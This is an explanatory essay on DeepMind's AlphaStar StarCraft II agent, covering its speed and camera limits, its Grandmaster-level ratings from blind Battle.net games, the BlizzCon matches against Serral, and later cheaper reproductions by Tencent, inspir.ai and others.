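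DeepMind based its claim that the interface made little difference on games between its own agents, in which camera and raw agents had similar ratings. Only one public game tested the claim against a person, and the person won. A single game cannot show that the camera made the agent weaker.

The players' first comments, published in DeepMind's announcement, gave the critics little support. MaNa praised "a very human style of gameplay" and said the games had made him realise how much he relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. TLO was surprised by the agent's strength and thought it had shown him strategies he had never considered. He later said the Nature version felt "very different" from the one in the January show, because of its new limits.

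### The limits on the Nature version

Vinyals and colleagues write that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers. They worked out the conditions for the Nature version with professional players and Blizzard employees. Besides the camera restriction, this version has a monitoring layer between the network and the game that allows at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. That is less than half the January allowance, if both limits count actions the same way. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that further limits apply over longer periods to keep the average reasonable.

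AlphaStar's reactions have two sources of delay. Processing and the network connection take about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action. The agent also waits between observations, for 370 milliseconds on average, so it may notice a surprise late. These figures do not simply add up to a typical reaction time of 480 milliseconds, because an event usually happens partway through a wait. If D is the time between observations, an event at a random moment goes unnoticed for an average of

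E[D²] / (2 · E[D])

If AlphaStar always waited 370 milliseconds between observations, an event would go unnoticed for 185 milliseconds on average. If half of the waits were 100 milliseconds and half 640, the average wait would still be 370, but an event would go unnoticed for about 284 milliseconds on average, because it is more likely to fall in a long wait. Adding the 110-millisecond delay gives average reaction times of roughly 300 to 400 milliseconds in these two examples. AlphaStar chooses the waits, however, so it can observe more often in a fight and react faster there. On the other hand, the 110-millisecond delay was absent in training, so the agent first had to cope with it in matches against people.

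### Why 22 actions can look like 500

The Nature version of AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute, but the game's counter often showed more. The counter registers an order with a target as two actions, so 22 such orders in five seconds come to 528 APM. If each order also counts as a new selection, the figure could reach 792. Duplicate actions are exempt from the limit but can still add to the count. They probably explain the highest figures for Zerg, whose players often give the same order to many units in a row. Vinyals and colleagues call the conversion between the two counts "non-trivial".

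The table compares the final snapshot of the Nature version with human players in Battle.net games. The peak is the rate a player exceeded only 0.1% of the time (the 99.9th percentile).

| Race and measure | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, peak | Humans, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, APM | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
| Terran, EPM | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss, APM | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
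| Protoss, EPM | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg, APM | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |
| Zerg, EPM | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar's average actions per minute (APM) was lower than the humans' for all three races, but its average effective actions per minute (EPM), which leaves out redundant actions, was 3% to 13% higher. Its peaks were clearly lower on both measures, by 27% to 48% for EPM.

The comparison of peaks has the same weakness as the January averages, because it mixes fighting with everything else. Korzekwa's replays suggest that the fastest human bursts come mostly outside combat and can include orders repeated by holding down a key, which even EPM does not seem to remove. One Zerg player's 4,166 EPM cannot have been individual clicks. Vinyals and colleagues do not report combat peaks separately, so their data do not show whether AlphaStar still fought faster than its opponents.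 Some replays that Korzekwa examined before the paper appeared suggest a large improvement. Players had shared them after games against suspected AlphaStar accounts, and the highest peaks he found reached 380 APM and occurred outside combat. He analysed these games less thoroughly than the earlier ones.

In the paper, TLO says that AlphaStar has excellent and precise control but "doesn't feel superhuman". He found it better than people in some respects and worse in others. He added that when AlphaStar played with the camera, it did not always catch everything if he attacked in several places at once, which made it feel more human. TLO was well placed to judge because he had played the January version, but he was also a team member and co-author, and the paper includes no comparable statement from an independent professional.

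### Advantages that remained

The Nature version still differed from a human player in several ways:

- **Exact execution.** AlphaStar does not use a mouse or keyboard, so it cannot misclick or press the wrong key, and it can carry out quite different actions from one moment to the next.
- **Targets off the screen.** It can aim some orders at points outside the camera more accurately than people can. Inside the camera it is less accurate, because it uses the same grid of 256 by 256 points for the whole map. On a map 256 distance units wide, the camera's rectangle would contain only 640 of those points.
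- **Selection.** It can select any set of its own units anywhere on the map, while people depend on the control groups they have prepared.
- **Information.** Its list of units still contains details that people have to infer or remember.
- **Bursts within the window.** The published limit covers five seconds as a whole, so it does not stop the agent from using most of its 22 actions in the first two. In February 2019, Irpan had suggested adding a limit for periods as short as one second.

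### What the speed limit and the camera cost

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents with different speed limits to measure how the limits affected their strength. They used the same map, match-up and short training run as in the League ablations. The middle column shows each limit converted into actions.

| Speed limit relative to AlphaStar's | Actions per five seconds | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
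| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | Any number | 1,392 |

Vinyals and colleagues write that reducing the action limit substantially weakens the agent. But halving it, to 11 actions every five seconds or 132 a minute, lowered the agent's rating by only 4 Elo points, a negligible loss. The losses became large only at a quarter of the normal limit and below. This supports DeepMind's view that AlphaStar's play does not depend on sheer speed.

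Agents with a higher limit were weaker, which the team had not expected. It suggested that these agents spent their training perfecting the control of individual units and learned fewer strategies. This fits Irpan's guess that tighter limits might push AlphaStar towards stronger strategies. But with the full 44 days of training, a faster agent might have learned both the unit control and the strategies.

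The experiment does not settle the January dispute. The test opponents were AlphaStar agents, which control their units as precisely as the agent they are playing, so extra speed may help less against them than against a person. When AlphaStar attacked MaNa with perfectly coordinated Stalkers, he could not control his Immortals as precisely. Measuring how much speed helped against people would have required games between professionals and otherwise identical agents with different limits, and DeepMind reported none.

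There is less evidence on the camera. Among agents trained only by imitation, the camera restriction raised the share of games that the agent failed to win against the Elite bot from 4% to 13%. In January, DeepMind had found almost no difference between the two interfaces after reinforcement learning. That training may have taught the agent to use the camera well, or the internal leaderboard may have been a poor measure. The camera agent's rating of over 7,000 on that leaderboard did not predict results against people, since the Nature version's best ladder rating, after 44 days of training, was 6,275.

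## The Battle.net test and what the Grandmaster rating shows

DeepMind's internal leaderboard compared agents only with other agents, so the company needed games against people to find out how good the Nature version was. AlphaStar played these games in the summer of 2019 on Battle.net's European ladder, against strangers who had their own ratings.

### How the test worked

In July, a pop-up window in StarCraft II let European players opt in to games against AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues report that most did. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, the normal matchmaking system chose the opponents, and a win or loss changed the human player's rating, as in any other ranked game. Players did not learn which of their opponents was AlphaStar.

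DeepMind wanted people to use their usual mix of strategies, and someone who knows that the opponent is a program may try unusual ones to confuse it. AlphaStar received no information about whom it was playing. Its networks stayed the same throughout, so it did not learn from the ladder games.

AlphaStar played on version 4.9.3 of StarCraft II and on four maps: Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy. Blizzard had changed the ladder's pool of seven maps a few weeks earlier, and the team chose not to retrain AlphaStar for the three new ones. Human players can also exclude up to three maps, so playing on only four was within the rules.

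The team tested three snapshots of each of its three agents, one agent per race:

- **Supervised**, which had only imitated people, played 30 games per race.
- **Mid**, after 27 days of League training, played 60 games per race.
- **Final**, after 44 days, played 30 games per race.

That makes 360 games in total, of which 90 belong to the version in the headlines.

### How players found the accounts

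Supervised and Mid started on new accounts without a rating. A strong player on such an account first meets weak opponents and climbs quickly. Korzekwa, who followed the suspected accounts at the time, puts their early win rate at 90% to 95%.

Players identified the accounts after about 50 games. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that some players noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Lowko, a Dutch streamer who played in the Master league, grew suspicious when an opponent lifted its buildings off the ground in a game it had clearly lost, then flew workers into his base to attack. Lowko won, and the replay showed that the opponent had never used a control group. Korzekwa thinks nobody plays without them at a high level.

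The team stopped the AlphaStar Mid test while its ratings were still rising, so Mid was probably somewhat stronger than those ratings. It had already reached the top 0.5% of players.

If Final had also started from the bottom, it would have used many of its 30 games on weak opponents and attracted attention again. The team therefore spread the games over several accounts and switched between them. They drew each account's starting rating at random from a range that was plausible given Mid's results, so Final met strong players from the beginning.

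### Turning results into a rating

Battle.net adjusts a player's rating only a little after each game, so after a few games the rating still depends heavily on where it started. Because the team had chosen the starting points itself, it ignored the ratings shown on AlphaStar Final's accounts and calculated new ones from the game results.

The calculation uses Blizzard's formula for the chance of winning, this time in full:

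P(win) = Φ((r − r′) / (400 · √(2 + u² + u′²)))

Besides the two ratings, the formula contains u and u′, which measure the uncertainty in each Battle.net rating on a scale from 0.1 to 1. The team used 0.1 for both, which gives the simpler form with 568 in the denominator. For example, AlphaStar Final's Protoss agent, rated 6,275, is 61 points below a player at TLO's average of 6,336. Dividing −61 by 568 gives −0.107, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 46% for AlphaStar.

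To estimate a rating, the team looked for the value of r that made the actual results most likely, treating every rating as equally plausible beforehand. Suppose an agent beats players rated 5,800 and 6,000 and loses to one rated 6,200. The probability of these three results is 20% if the agent's true rating is 6,000, 24% if it is 6,300, and 19% if it is 6,600. The best estimate is close to 6,300, but the other two values fit nearly as well because three games contain very little information.

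The method also assumes that the games are independent and that AlphaStar's chance of beating an opponent of a given rating stays the same. These assumptions are reasonable if opponents don't know they are playing AlphaStar. They would fail if players recognised it and told others about its weaknesses, which is another reason the team took care to keep it anonymous.

### The results

Final won 61 of its 90 games. The last column of the table applies the formula to an opponent at TLO's average rating.

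| Race | Supervised rating | Final rating | Final's wins and losses | Predicted wins against a player rated 6,336 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25–5 | 46% |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18–12 | 31% |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18–12 | 19% |

AlphaStar Supervised had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players. AlphaStar Final was rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 players on the European server who had played enough in the preceding months for Battle.net to place them in a league. League training raised the rating by more than 2,000 points for each race. It also changed the highest-rated race from Terran to Protoss.

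The Terran and Zerg agents have the same record, but their ratings are 213 points apart because the Terran agent faced stronger opponents. If all of an agent's opponents had had the same rating, a record of 18–12 would place them about 145 points below the agent, and a record of 25–5 about 550 points below. Typical opponents would then have been rated around 5,900 for the Terran agent and around 5,700 for the Protoss and Zerg agents. This estimate is rough because the real opponents varied, and some were professionals. But it means that the Protoss agent's rating of 6,275 comes largely from beating players several hundred points weaker than TLO, and much less from games against players at his level.

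### How precise the ratings are

Luck can have a large effect on results over thirty games. The margin of error below is a rough estimate that does not come from the paper.

If AlphaStar were exactly as strong as its opponents, it would win half of its games on average, but its win rate over 30 games would typically be off by about 9 percentage points (√(0.25 / 30) ≈ 0.091). Near an even match, one MMR point changes the chance of winning by about 0.07 percentage points (0.399 / 568), so an error of that size in the win rate shifts the rating by about 130 points. The true strength should be within two standard errors of the measured rating about 95% of the time, which for the Terran agent means between 5,790 and 6,310.

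The standard error for Protoss is larger, about 155, because a lopsided score gives a less precise rating than an even one. The 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg is a little over twice its standard error, so Protoss was probably the stronger agent. The gaps between Terran and the other two could easily be due to chance.

Vinyals and colleagues checked their calculation on TLO. His 200 most recent matches gave an estimate of 6,334, while his reported Battle.net ratings averaged 6,336. This is good evidence that the method reproduces Blizzard's system for an established player, but weaker evidence about AlphaStar, because both of TLO's figures come from the same matches and share whatever luck he had in them. Even with 200 games, the standard error is about 50 points. The team also compared actual win rates with the formula's predictions, which closely matched the results for AlphaStar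 and for people rated above 6,000.

### Grandmaster level with all three races

Grandmaster is limited to 200 players per region, which is 0.22% of Europe's 90,000 players. Ranking above 99.8% of players is therefore almost the same as being at Grandmaster level. The three Final agents were on average in the top 0.15%, or about 135th place in Europe.

The Grandmaster claim looks safe for the Protoss and Terran agents. The Zerg agent has the least room for error. Its true strength could well be 100 or 200 points below its estimate, and the paper shows the range of Grandmaster ratings only in a chart. Blizzard also limited the experiment to Europe, so nobody knows what rank AlphaStar would have earned in South Korea, the traditional centre of professional StarCraft.

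AlphaStar was rated Grandmaster with all three races, but it used a separate neural network for each. A person who did the same would be using one brain for all three, although very few people attempt this. The Protoss agent won all four of its games against Terran opponents, while the Terran agent won four of eight against Protoss and four of seven against Zerg. These are too few games to tell whether AlphaStar had a bad match-up.

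### "Without simplification"

Vinyals and colleagues call AlphaStar the first agent to reach the highest human league of a widespread professional esport "without simplification of the game". DeepMind used the phrase "without any game restrictions", which it had also used in January for play limited to one race and one map.

DeepMind's announcement states that AlphaStar used "the same maps and conditions as human players", which is much closer to the truth this time. AlphaStar played the standard one-on-one game, against all races, in the same version as everybody else. The main exception is that it played on only four of the seven maps. A good player can learn a new map in an evening, but AlphaStar had not trained on the new maps, and the team reported no test of how well its skill carried over to them.

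AlphaStar's interface still differed from a person's. Blizzard told the players who opted in that AlphaStar could move units only to places within its camera view, which was slightly wrong, because it could also send them to points outside. The difference doesn't change the rules of StarCraft II, but it makes the word "conditions" in DeepMind's announcement less accurate.

Whether AlphaStar was first depends on how much weight one gives to the simplifications used by OpenAI Five, which had already defeated a professional Dota 2 team and 99.4% of online players. In one respect OpenAI Five's result was stronger, because AlphaStar's ladder games included no match against a top team or a world champion. Vinyals and colleagues point out that OpenAI Five played with some simplified rules and a restricted set of characters, used hand-coded components for parts of the game, and had no camera limit.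 AlphaStar's claim to be first holds if those differences are taken into account.

### The distance to the best professionals

TLO is the only professional player whose rating Vinyals and colleagues give. AlphaStar's Protoss agent was rated 61 points below him, its Terran agent 288 and its Zerg agent 501, an average of 283. The margin of error is wide enough that the Protoss agent may have been as strong as TLO, but the Zerg agent was almost certainly weaker.

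Korzekwa had reached a similar conclusion in September 2019, before the paper appeared. From replays, players' reports and his own memory of the accounts' records, he estimated that AlphaStar won most of its games against Grandmasters but would not be the favourite in a rematch with TLO. A participant in the LessWrong discussion who watched the Grandmaster-level games counted an average win rate of 55% against Grandmasters across the three races. Final's 68% win rate over all 90 games therefore seems to include many wins against players below Grandmaster.

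The best players of 2019 were further ahead of AlphaStar. MaNa ranked above TLO, and *Road to BlizzCon 2019* (Wax, 2019) describes the Finnish Zerg player Joona "Serral" Sotala as the long-standing number one on Aligulac, a site that ranks professionals by their match results. If a player like Serral had a ladder rating of 7,000, the Protoss agent would be 725 points behind and would win about 10% of games against him, the Terran agent about 5% and the Zerg agent about 2%.

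The January camera prototype had exceeded a rating of 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. If the two scales matched, that prototype would have beaten the Nature version's Protoss agent nine times out of ten. The comparison is doubtful, though, because the January figure comes from games between agents under looser speed limits. The tighter limits may have weakened the Nature version, and the internal scale may have overstated the prototype's strength. DeepMind never put the January version on the ladder, so there is no way to tell how much each factor contributed to the gap.

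### Why nobody tested repeated play

A rating measures how a player does against a changing series of opponents who know nothing about that player. Professionals study each other's recordings for weeks and may then play five or seven games in a row against each other. Vinyals and colleagues write that their test conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

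The Battle.net test was blind, so it could not show how well AlphaStar would hold up against players who knew what it was and tried to exploit it. AlphaStar would probably have done worse against them than a person with the same rating, because a person who loses twice to the same trick starts to expect it, while AlphaStar's network did not change between games. Training against the League's exploiters had already removed some weaknesses, but only ones that agents much like AlphaStar could find.

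The best direct evidence comes from BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in California, where visitors could play AlphaStar on 1 and 2 November 2019, shortly after the paper appeared. *Take That, Humans!*, a newsletter item, describes them standing in line to lose to it. According to a participant in the LessWrong discussion, one streamer won seven of ten games there without a warm-up or his own equipment. The participant thought the streamer had largely figured AlphaStar out by the end, and expected him to win more than 90% of the next hundred games.

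That forecast goes well beyond the result behind it, since a streamer equal to AlphaStar would still win at least seven of ten games about 17% of the time. The more interesting claim is that he got better at beating AlphaStar as he went along. One would expect this against an opponent that cannot adapt, but nobody played the hundred games that would have tested the forecast.

### What the replays show

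DeepMind released the replays of the ladder games, so players could look for the causes of AlphaStar's defeats. They mostly praised its economy and its control of units in battle, but found weaknesses in its planning and its responses to the opponent.

Korzekwa lists cases in which the suspected AlphaStar accounts blocked their own way out of the base with buildings. The LessWrong essay on AlphaStar describes a game in which AlphaStar, playing Terran, had surrounded its newly made units with its own factories. Terran factories can fly, so lifting one would have freed the units. Instead, AlphaStar destroyed a building and immediately began rebuilding it, before the units had got out. Participants in the discussion traced this game to the Mid snapshot. One of them guessed that Final would make the same kind of mistake, because the two snapshots were close in strength.

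Korzekwa mentions that AlphaStar often continued with a plan that was no longer working, and that it tended to crowd units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single well-placed enemy. The professional player Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha found AlphaStar impressive but described a game it lost to an unusual army made up entirely of aircraft.

Good players scout the opponent's buildings, because these reveal which units will come later. One participant in the LessWrong discussion at first thought that AlphaStar reacted only to armies it could see and never scouted for buildings. He changed his mind after watching a StarCraft talk show where Vinyals and TLO presented a game in which AlphaStar went to check for a particular Zerg building. But they also conceded that AlphaStar scouted less well than it did other things, and that this held back some of its strategies.

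TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that he had seen AlphaStar make many mistakes, such as blowing up its own units with a weapon that damages everything in an area.

These observations come from people who picked out striking moments, and no one has published a systematic count of why AlphaStar lost. Humans at the same rating also make serious mistakes. But several observers independently noticed the same habits, and DeepMind itself confirmed the scouting weakness. Korzekwa could not decide whether more training would have fixed such flaws or whether they pointed to a harder problem.

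### Serral at BlizzCon

Serral, the 2018 world champion, also played AlphaStar at BlizzCon and lost four of five games. The fullest description comes from the LessWrong essayist, writing in the discussion as an experienced spectator. According to this account, DeepMind used its newest version of AlphaStar, which played Protoss in three games and Terran and Zerg in one each.

AlphaStar won the three Protoss games with an excellent economy and precise control, especially of Disruptors, which fire slow explosive charges that the player has to steer. Controlling several Disruptors at once during a battle is very hard for a person. AlphaStar still left gaps between its buildings, and Serral's units came through them to kill workers. In one game it built the wrong units, lost an entire army and won only narrowly with a final attack.

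As Zerg, AlphaStar won with a polished early attack that only just succeeded. The author thought Serral had seen it coming and could have held it off by playing more cautiously.

AlphaStar lost as Terran. It did not wall off its bases, and it made only units that are good against an early Zerg attack. Serral survived into the late game and built the powerful units available then. AlphaStar repeatedly lost its army to these units and rebuilt it with the same types as before. The author suggests that the League's Zerg agents never learned to play the late game, so the Terran agent never had to learn to counter it. This fits the narrow range of units that the Zerg agent built on the ladder.

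The score was much better than AlphaStar's ladder rating would predict. If Serral's rating was 7,000 and AlphaStar played all five games at the level of its best ladder rating, it had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning at least four. So either this AlphaStar was much stronger than the one on the ladder, or Serral was much weaker than usual, or both. There is a good case that Serral was weaker. A participant in the discussion objected that he had played without a warm-up and without his own equipment, and that being world champion does not correlate well with skill at playing against AI. A player who relies on speed loses a good deal with an unfamiliar keyboard and mouse. The newer version of AlphaStar may also have been better, but DeepMind's paper covers only the agents from the summer.

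Five games under such conditions can't show that AlphaStar had overtaken the best player in the world, but they show that its strongest race could beat him on a bad day. That would have seemed very unlikely from the ladder ratings alone.

### Critics and DeepMind's answers

DeepMind told Scientific American that it considered the StarCraft II challenge completed, although AlphaStar, unlike DeepMind's chess and Go programs, could not beat the best player. David Churchill, the organiser of a long-running StarCraft bot contest, called AlphaStar by far the strongest program for any StarCraft game. But he thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen and said it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, said he had not expected an essentially superhuman program for another couple of years.

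The two judgements are closer than they seem. A program ranked about 135th in Europe is far better than almost everyone who plays the game but well short of the champion, so it is "superhuman" only in comparison with the average player.

Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, admitted he had been wrong in July to expect AlphaStar to beat everyone in blind games. He had reasoned that DeepMind usually announces things only when it is sure of them, but later concluded that it may have disclosed the ladder test partly for legal reasons. In February he had put the chance that a speed-limited AlphaStar would beat any professional within a year at a little over 50%. By November he had lowered it to about 45%.

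Irpan describes a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game and won anyway through very good mechanics (its control of units and its economy). He does not count this against AlphaStar. In chess, a program can only become superhuman by finding better moves, so people can learn from it. In StarCraft, winning also depends on carrying out moves well, so a program that can win by carrying out mediocre decisions extremely well does not need to find better ones.

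The UK's top player, Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, was disappointed for much the same reason. He said that AlphaStar "often didn't make the most efficient, strategic decisions".

DeepMind said the new limits had pushed AlphaStar towards better decisions. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that its earlier style had been "a little bit degenerate", relying on one favoured unit and one perfectly executed attack to end the game. He saw more varied strategies after the team tightened the speed limits. Vinyals said the limits had made AlphaStar's skills possible, because it had to decide which units to control and which to leave for later.

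DeepMind's experiments give some support to the idea that the speed limit improved AlphaStar's play, since agents with a higher limit ended up weaker. But the critics were complaining about what AlphaStar still could not do. It lost on the ladder and at BlizzCon mostly because it put buildings in the wrong place, scouted poorly and failed to change plans, and a lower speed limit had not fixed any of these problems.

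David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, said that the lab "may rest at this point" and not try to reach the level of the very best players. The LessWrong essay had taken the October announcement as a sign that DeepMind was giving up while claiming victory. After the games against Serral, its author withdrew that charge but stood by his criticism of AlphaStar's play.

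## Reproductions, cheaper versions and later StarCraft agents

By the time DeepMind stopped at Grandmaster level, other teams were already rebuilding AlphaStar. Most were in China, at Tencent, the start-up inspir.ai and Nanjing University, and all had far less computing power than DeepMind. Their results are evidence of whether the method works outside DeepMind and which of its parts are necessary.

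### What DeepMind released

Alongside the Nature paper, DeepMind published pseudocode for the training, a text file describing the network, and, according to its October 2019 announcement, the replays of all AlphaStar's ladder games. It did not publish the training code or the trained networks, so outsiders could study how AlphaStar played but could not run it or repeat its ablations.

According to Tencent's *TStarBot-X*, the AlphaStar paper also gave little detail on how to prepare human games for imitation. A replay records the same right-click command when a player sends soldiers to attack and when a player tells a Hatchery, the main Zerg building, where to send new units. The Tencent team had to separate such meanings before training its network to imitate human play. The network still beat the built-in Elite bot in only 68% of games. Training it more often on rare commands and less often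 on idle moments raised this to 85%.

In 2023, Mathieu and colleagues at DeepMind also released the network architecture, the data pipeline and an agent trained by imitation. Their list of released material does not include the League code or the networks that played on Battle.net. The imitation stage was therefore the part outsiders could now run, and by itself it had reached a rating of only about 3,700.

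### What a full run would cost

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a paper about reusing earlier training instead of starting again, estimates that repeating the League run would cost an independent researcher $3,244,032. This is the run's 405,504 TPU-hours at $8 each, Google's cloud price at the time.

The estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out tuning, evaluation and the CPUs that ran the games. Running about 50,000 CPU cores for 44 days takes about 53 million core-hours, which would add half a million dollars at one cent per core-hour. A team that got the settings wrong twice would pay for everything three times. David Silver had said that an academic institution could probably match AlphaStar's results, but at these prices that depended on finding a cheaper method.

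Three teams saved computing power by training agents for a single race on a single map, and tested them against strong human players. The table compares these agents with the Nature version of AlphaStar. The step counts for TStarBot-X and SCC are calculated from the speeds reported in their papers.

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of paper | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 |
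| Race | All three | Zerg | Terran | Protoss |
| Human replays for imitation | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 | 120,938 |
| Days of League training | 44 | 57 | 58 | 50 |
| Steps processed by a main agent | 190 billion | 33 billion | 4 billion | 44 billion |

*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) presents StarCraft Commander (SCC), an agent built at inspir.ai. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents ROA-Star, from another Tencent team.

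Huang and colleagues write that ROA-Star needed orders of magnitude fewer resources than AlphaStar. Its main agent processed about a quarter as many steps, and its whole league, with four learners instead of 12, processed about a thirteenth as many. Training still took 50 days on 256 graphics processors (GPUs), so a laboratory with eight such GPUs would need more than four years. SCC reduced the resources needed by much more.

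### Why a small copy of the League failed

The TStarBot-X team first copied AlphaStar's League as closely as it could at a smaller scale, with learners that together processed about one thirtieth as many steps per second as AlphaStar's. The agents kept improving, but in several attempts the main agent settled within days on an early attack with either Zerglings or Roaches. The whole league produced only a few types of unit.

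The Tencent team attributes much of the trouble to the exploiters. In AlphaStar's League, an exploiter that restarts from the imitation-trained network has up to 4 × 10⁹ steps to catch up with the main agents. That many steps took less than a day at DeepMind but would have taken more than ten days on the Tencent team's hardware. With shorter training periods, the exploiters could not catch up and exposed few of the main agent's weaknesses.

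All three teams responded by giving exploiters a better start:

- **TStarBot-X** trained six extra imitating networks, each on human games with a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from those. Others continued from an old exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent.
- **SCC** started new exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded each for following one chosen human strategy, or a small set of them.
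- **ROA-Star** started 30% of its exploiters from the current main agent and had them perfect strategies that already worked well. Another 50% started from the imitating network and practised strategies that the main agent carried out badly. The remaining 20% worked as in AlphaStar.

Wang and colleagues give the example of an early attack that human players often make with Reapers, fast Terran soldiers that can jump up cliffs. SCC's exploiters had great difficulty discovering and executing this attack when they were rewarded only for winning. They learned it when given a human strategy to follow, and the main agent then learned to defend against it, including when human players used it.

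In the Nature paper, Vinyals and colleagues interpreted the exploiters' falling success late in training as a sign that the main agents had become robust. Huang and colleagues re-ran AlphaStar's method for ten days on their own hardware and saw the same decline. But in ROA-Star's modified league, the exploiters kept producing evenly matched opponents for the main agent. The decline can therefore happen because exploiters start too far behind, even when the main agents still have weaknesses.

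Huang and colleagues then had the ten-day main agents of the AlphaStar copy and of ROA-Star play every model from both leagues. The AlphaStar copy won 70% of games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent, while ROA-Star won 84% on average and 44% against its toughest. The copy had only about a twentieth of the training steps of a full AlphaStar learner, so the comparison shows which method does better with limited training but is weaker evidence about DeepMind's full run.

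### Teaching an agent to scout

In AlphaStar's ladder replays, Huang and colleagues also saw it lose games because it scouted poorly. Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, which a player can stop if a scout notices it in time.

Their remedy starts with human replays. A separate network learns to predict what the opponent is hiding, such as how many of each unit it has and which technologies it is researching, from the enemy units and buildings seen so far. The main network receives a summary of these predictions. The team also rewards the agent for improving them. The prediction error at time t is

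H(t) = −Σᵢ yᵢ · log Pᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for each true fact about the opponent and 0 otherwise, and Pᵢ is the probability that the network gave it. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives

r = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0)

where t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds at which the error is lowest. Suppose the network gives a 10% chance to a hidden building that does exist. The error for this fact is 2.30. If a scout then finds evidence that raises the probability to 90%, the error falls to 0.11 and the agent earns about 2.2. The agent pays nothing when the error rises, because predictions naturally become harder as a game goes on. The reward requires the true state of the opponent, which is available in training for the same reason as it is for AlphaStar's value function.

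The team tested the idea on four opponents, each trained to play one fixed strategy. Against the one that relied on Stalkers with the Blink ability, the win rate rose from 22% to 52%. Against the other three, it rose by 6 to 10 percentage points.

### Which parts of AlphaStar survived

| Part of AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players first | Kept | Kept | Kept |
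| Strategy statistic z | Kept | Kept | Kept and extended to exploiters |
| KL penalty | Kept, with a second penalty added | Kept | Kept |
| V-trace | Kept | Replaced by PPO | Kept |
| UPGO | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Main agents and exploiters | Kept, with new exploiters | Kept, with three main agents | Kept, with new exploiters |
| Camera restriction | Dropped | Dropped | None described |

Every team kept all three uses of human data, which agrees with DeepMind's ablation. The amount of data mattered much less. SCC's network won slightly more than 70% of its games against the Elite bot after learning from 4,638 replays, and it did about as well with 105,034 under the same settings. The larger set helped only when the team also doubled the number of examples in each update. Mathieu and colleagues likewise found that a tenth of their 2.8 million recordings worked almost as well as the full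 set.

The Tencent team found that the KL penalty held its main agent back by keeping it close to an imitating network that sometimes lost to players in the Platinum league, the fourth of the ladder's seven. For the last 15 days of training, the team added another penalty, applied only in the first four minutes of a game, for departing from the agent's own version of about 12 hours earlier. Progress then sped up markedly. This partly supports Liu's complaint that the KL penalty limits exploration, although the penalty may do little harm when the imitating network is as good as AlphaStar's.

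SCC also shows that AlphaStar's update rules were replaceable, since it used PPO and no UPGO. Its value function shared most of its network with the policy and seems to have used only the agent's own view of the game. In DeepMind's ablation, removing the opponent's observations from the value function's input had cut the win rate from 82% to 22%. Wang and colleagues did not run this comparison, so SCC might have been better with those observations, but an agent could evidently become very strong without them.

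Other copies give less evidence about AlphaStar's strength. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, rebuilt the program from the paper and pseudocode with smaller settings. AlphaStar's Final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked players and won 61 of 90 games, but the mini-AlphaStar paper gives 99.8% as the win rate against people. *Revisiting of AlphaStar* used new versions of this copy for ablations, and Ecosyste.ms lists its code as a comparison of the raw interface with a human one. Liu, Pang and colleagues, in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, saved computation by extracting common action sequences from expert games and letting the agent choose among those, which makes the set of possible actions about ten times smaller.

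DI-star is an open-source platform for training StarCraft II agents. Its developers released it in July 2021 and last changed the code in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. It trains agents in the same two stages as AlphaStar, imitation and then reinforcement learning, according to SourcePulse's *DI-star* page. The developers advertise "grand-master agents", which is their own description and not a ladder rating.

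### Games against people

None of the three teams could test its agent on Battle.net, since that requires Blizzard's permission. They invited players instead.

TStarBot-X won all 24 of its games against two Master players, neither of whom specialised in Zerg, the race they had to play. It beat one Grandmaster 7–0 and another 4–1. The Grandmaster who won a game against it found it poor at handling several attacks at once.

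SCC won 17 of 20 games against four players rated between 3,800 and 5,500. On 21 June 2020 it beat two Chinese professionals, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. An equally strong agent would win all four games about 6% of the time, so the result is only modest evidence that SCC was stronger. In one game against TIME, it used large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground. People seldom play this way, and Wang and colleagues report that some players then copied the strategy.

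ROA-Star had the hardest test. Three professionals, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, each played 20 games against it, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch the recordings between games, and the team encouraged them to look for weaknesses. Two chose to be paid by result, at 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss. ROA-Star drew 10–10 with Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8. It then played two best-of-three matches against herO, whom Aligulac ranked the world's second-best Protoss player, winning the first 2–0 and losing the second 1–2.

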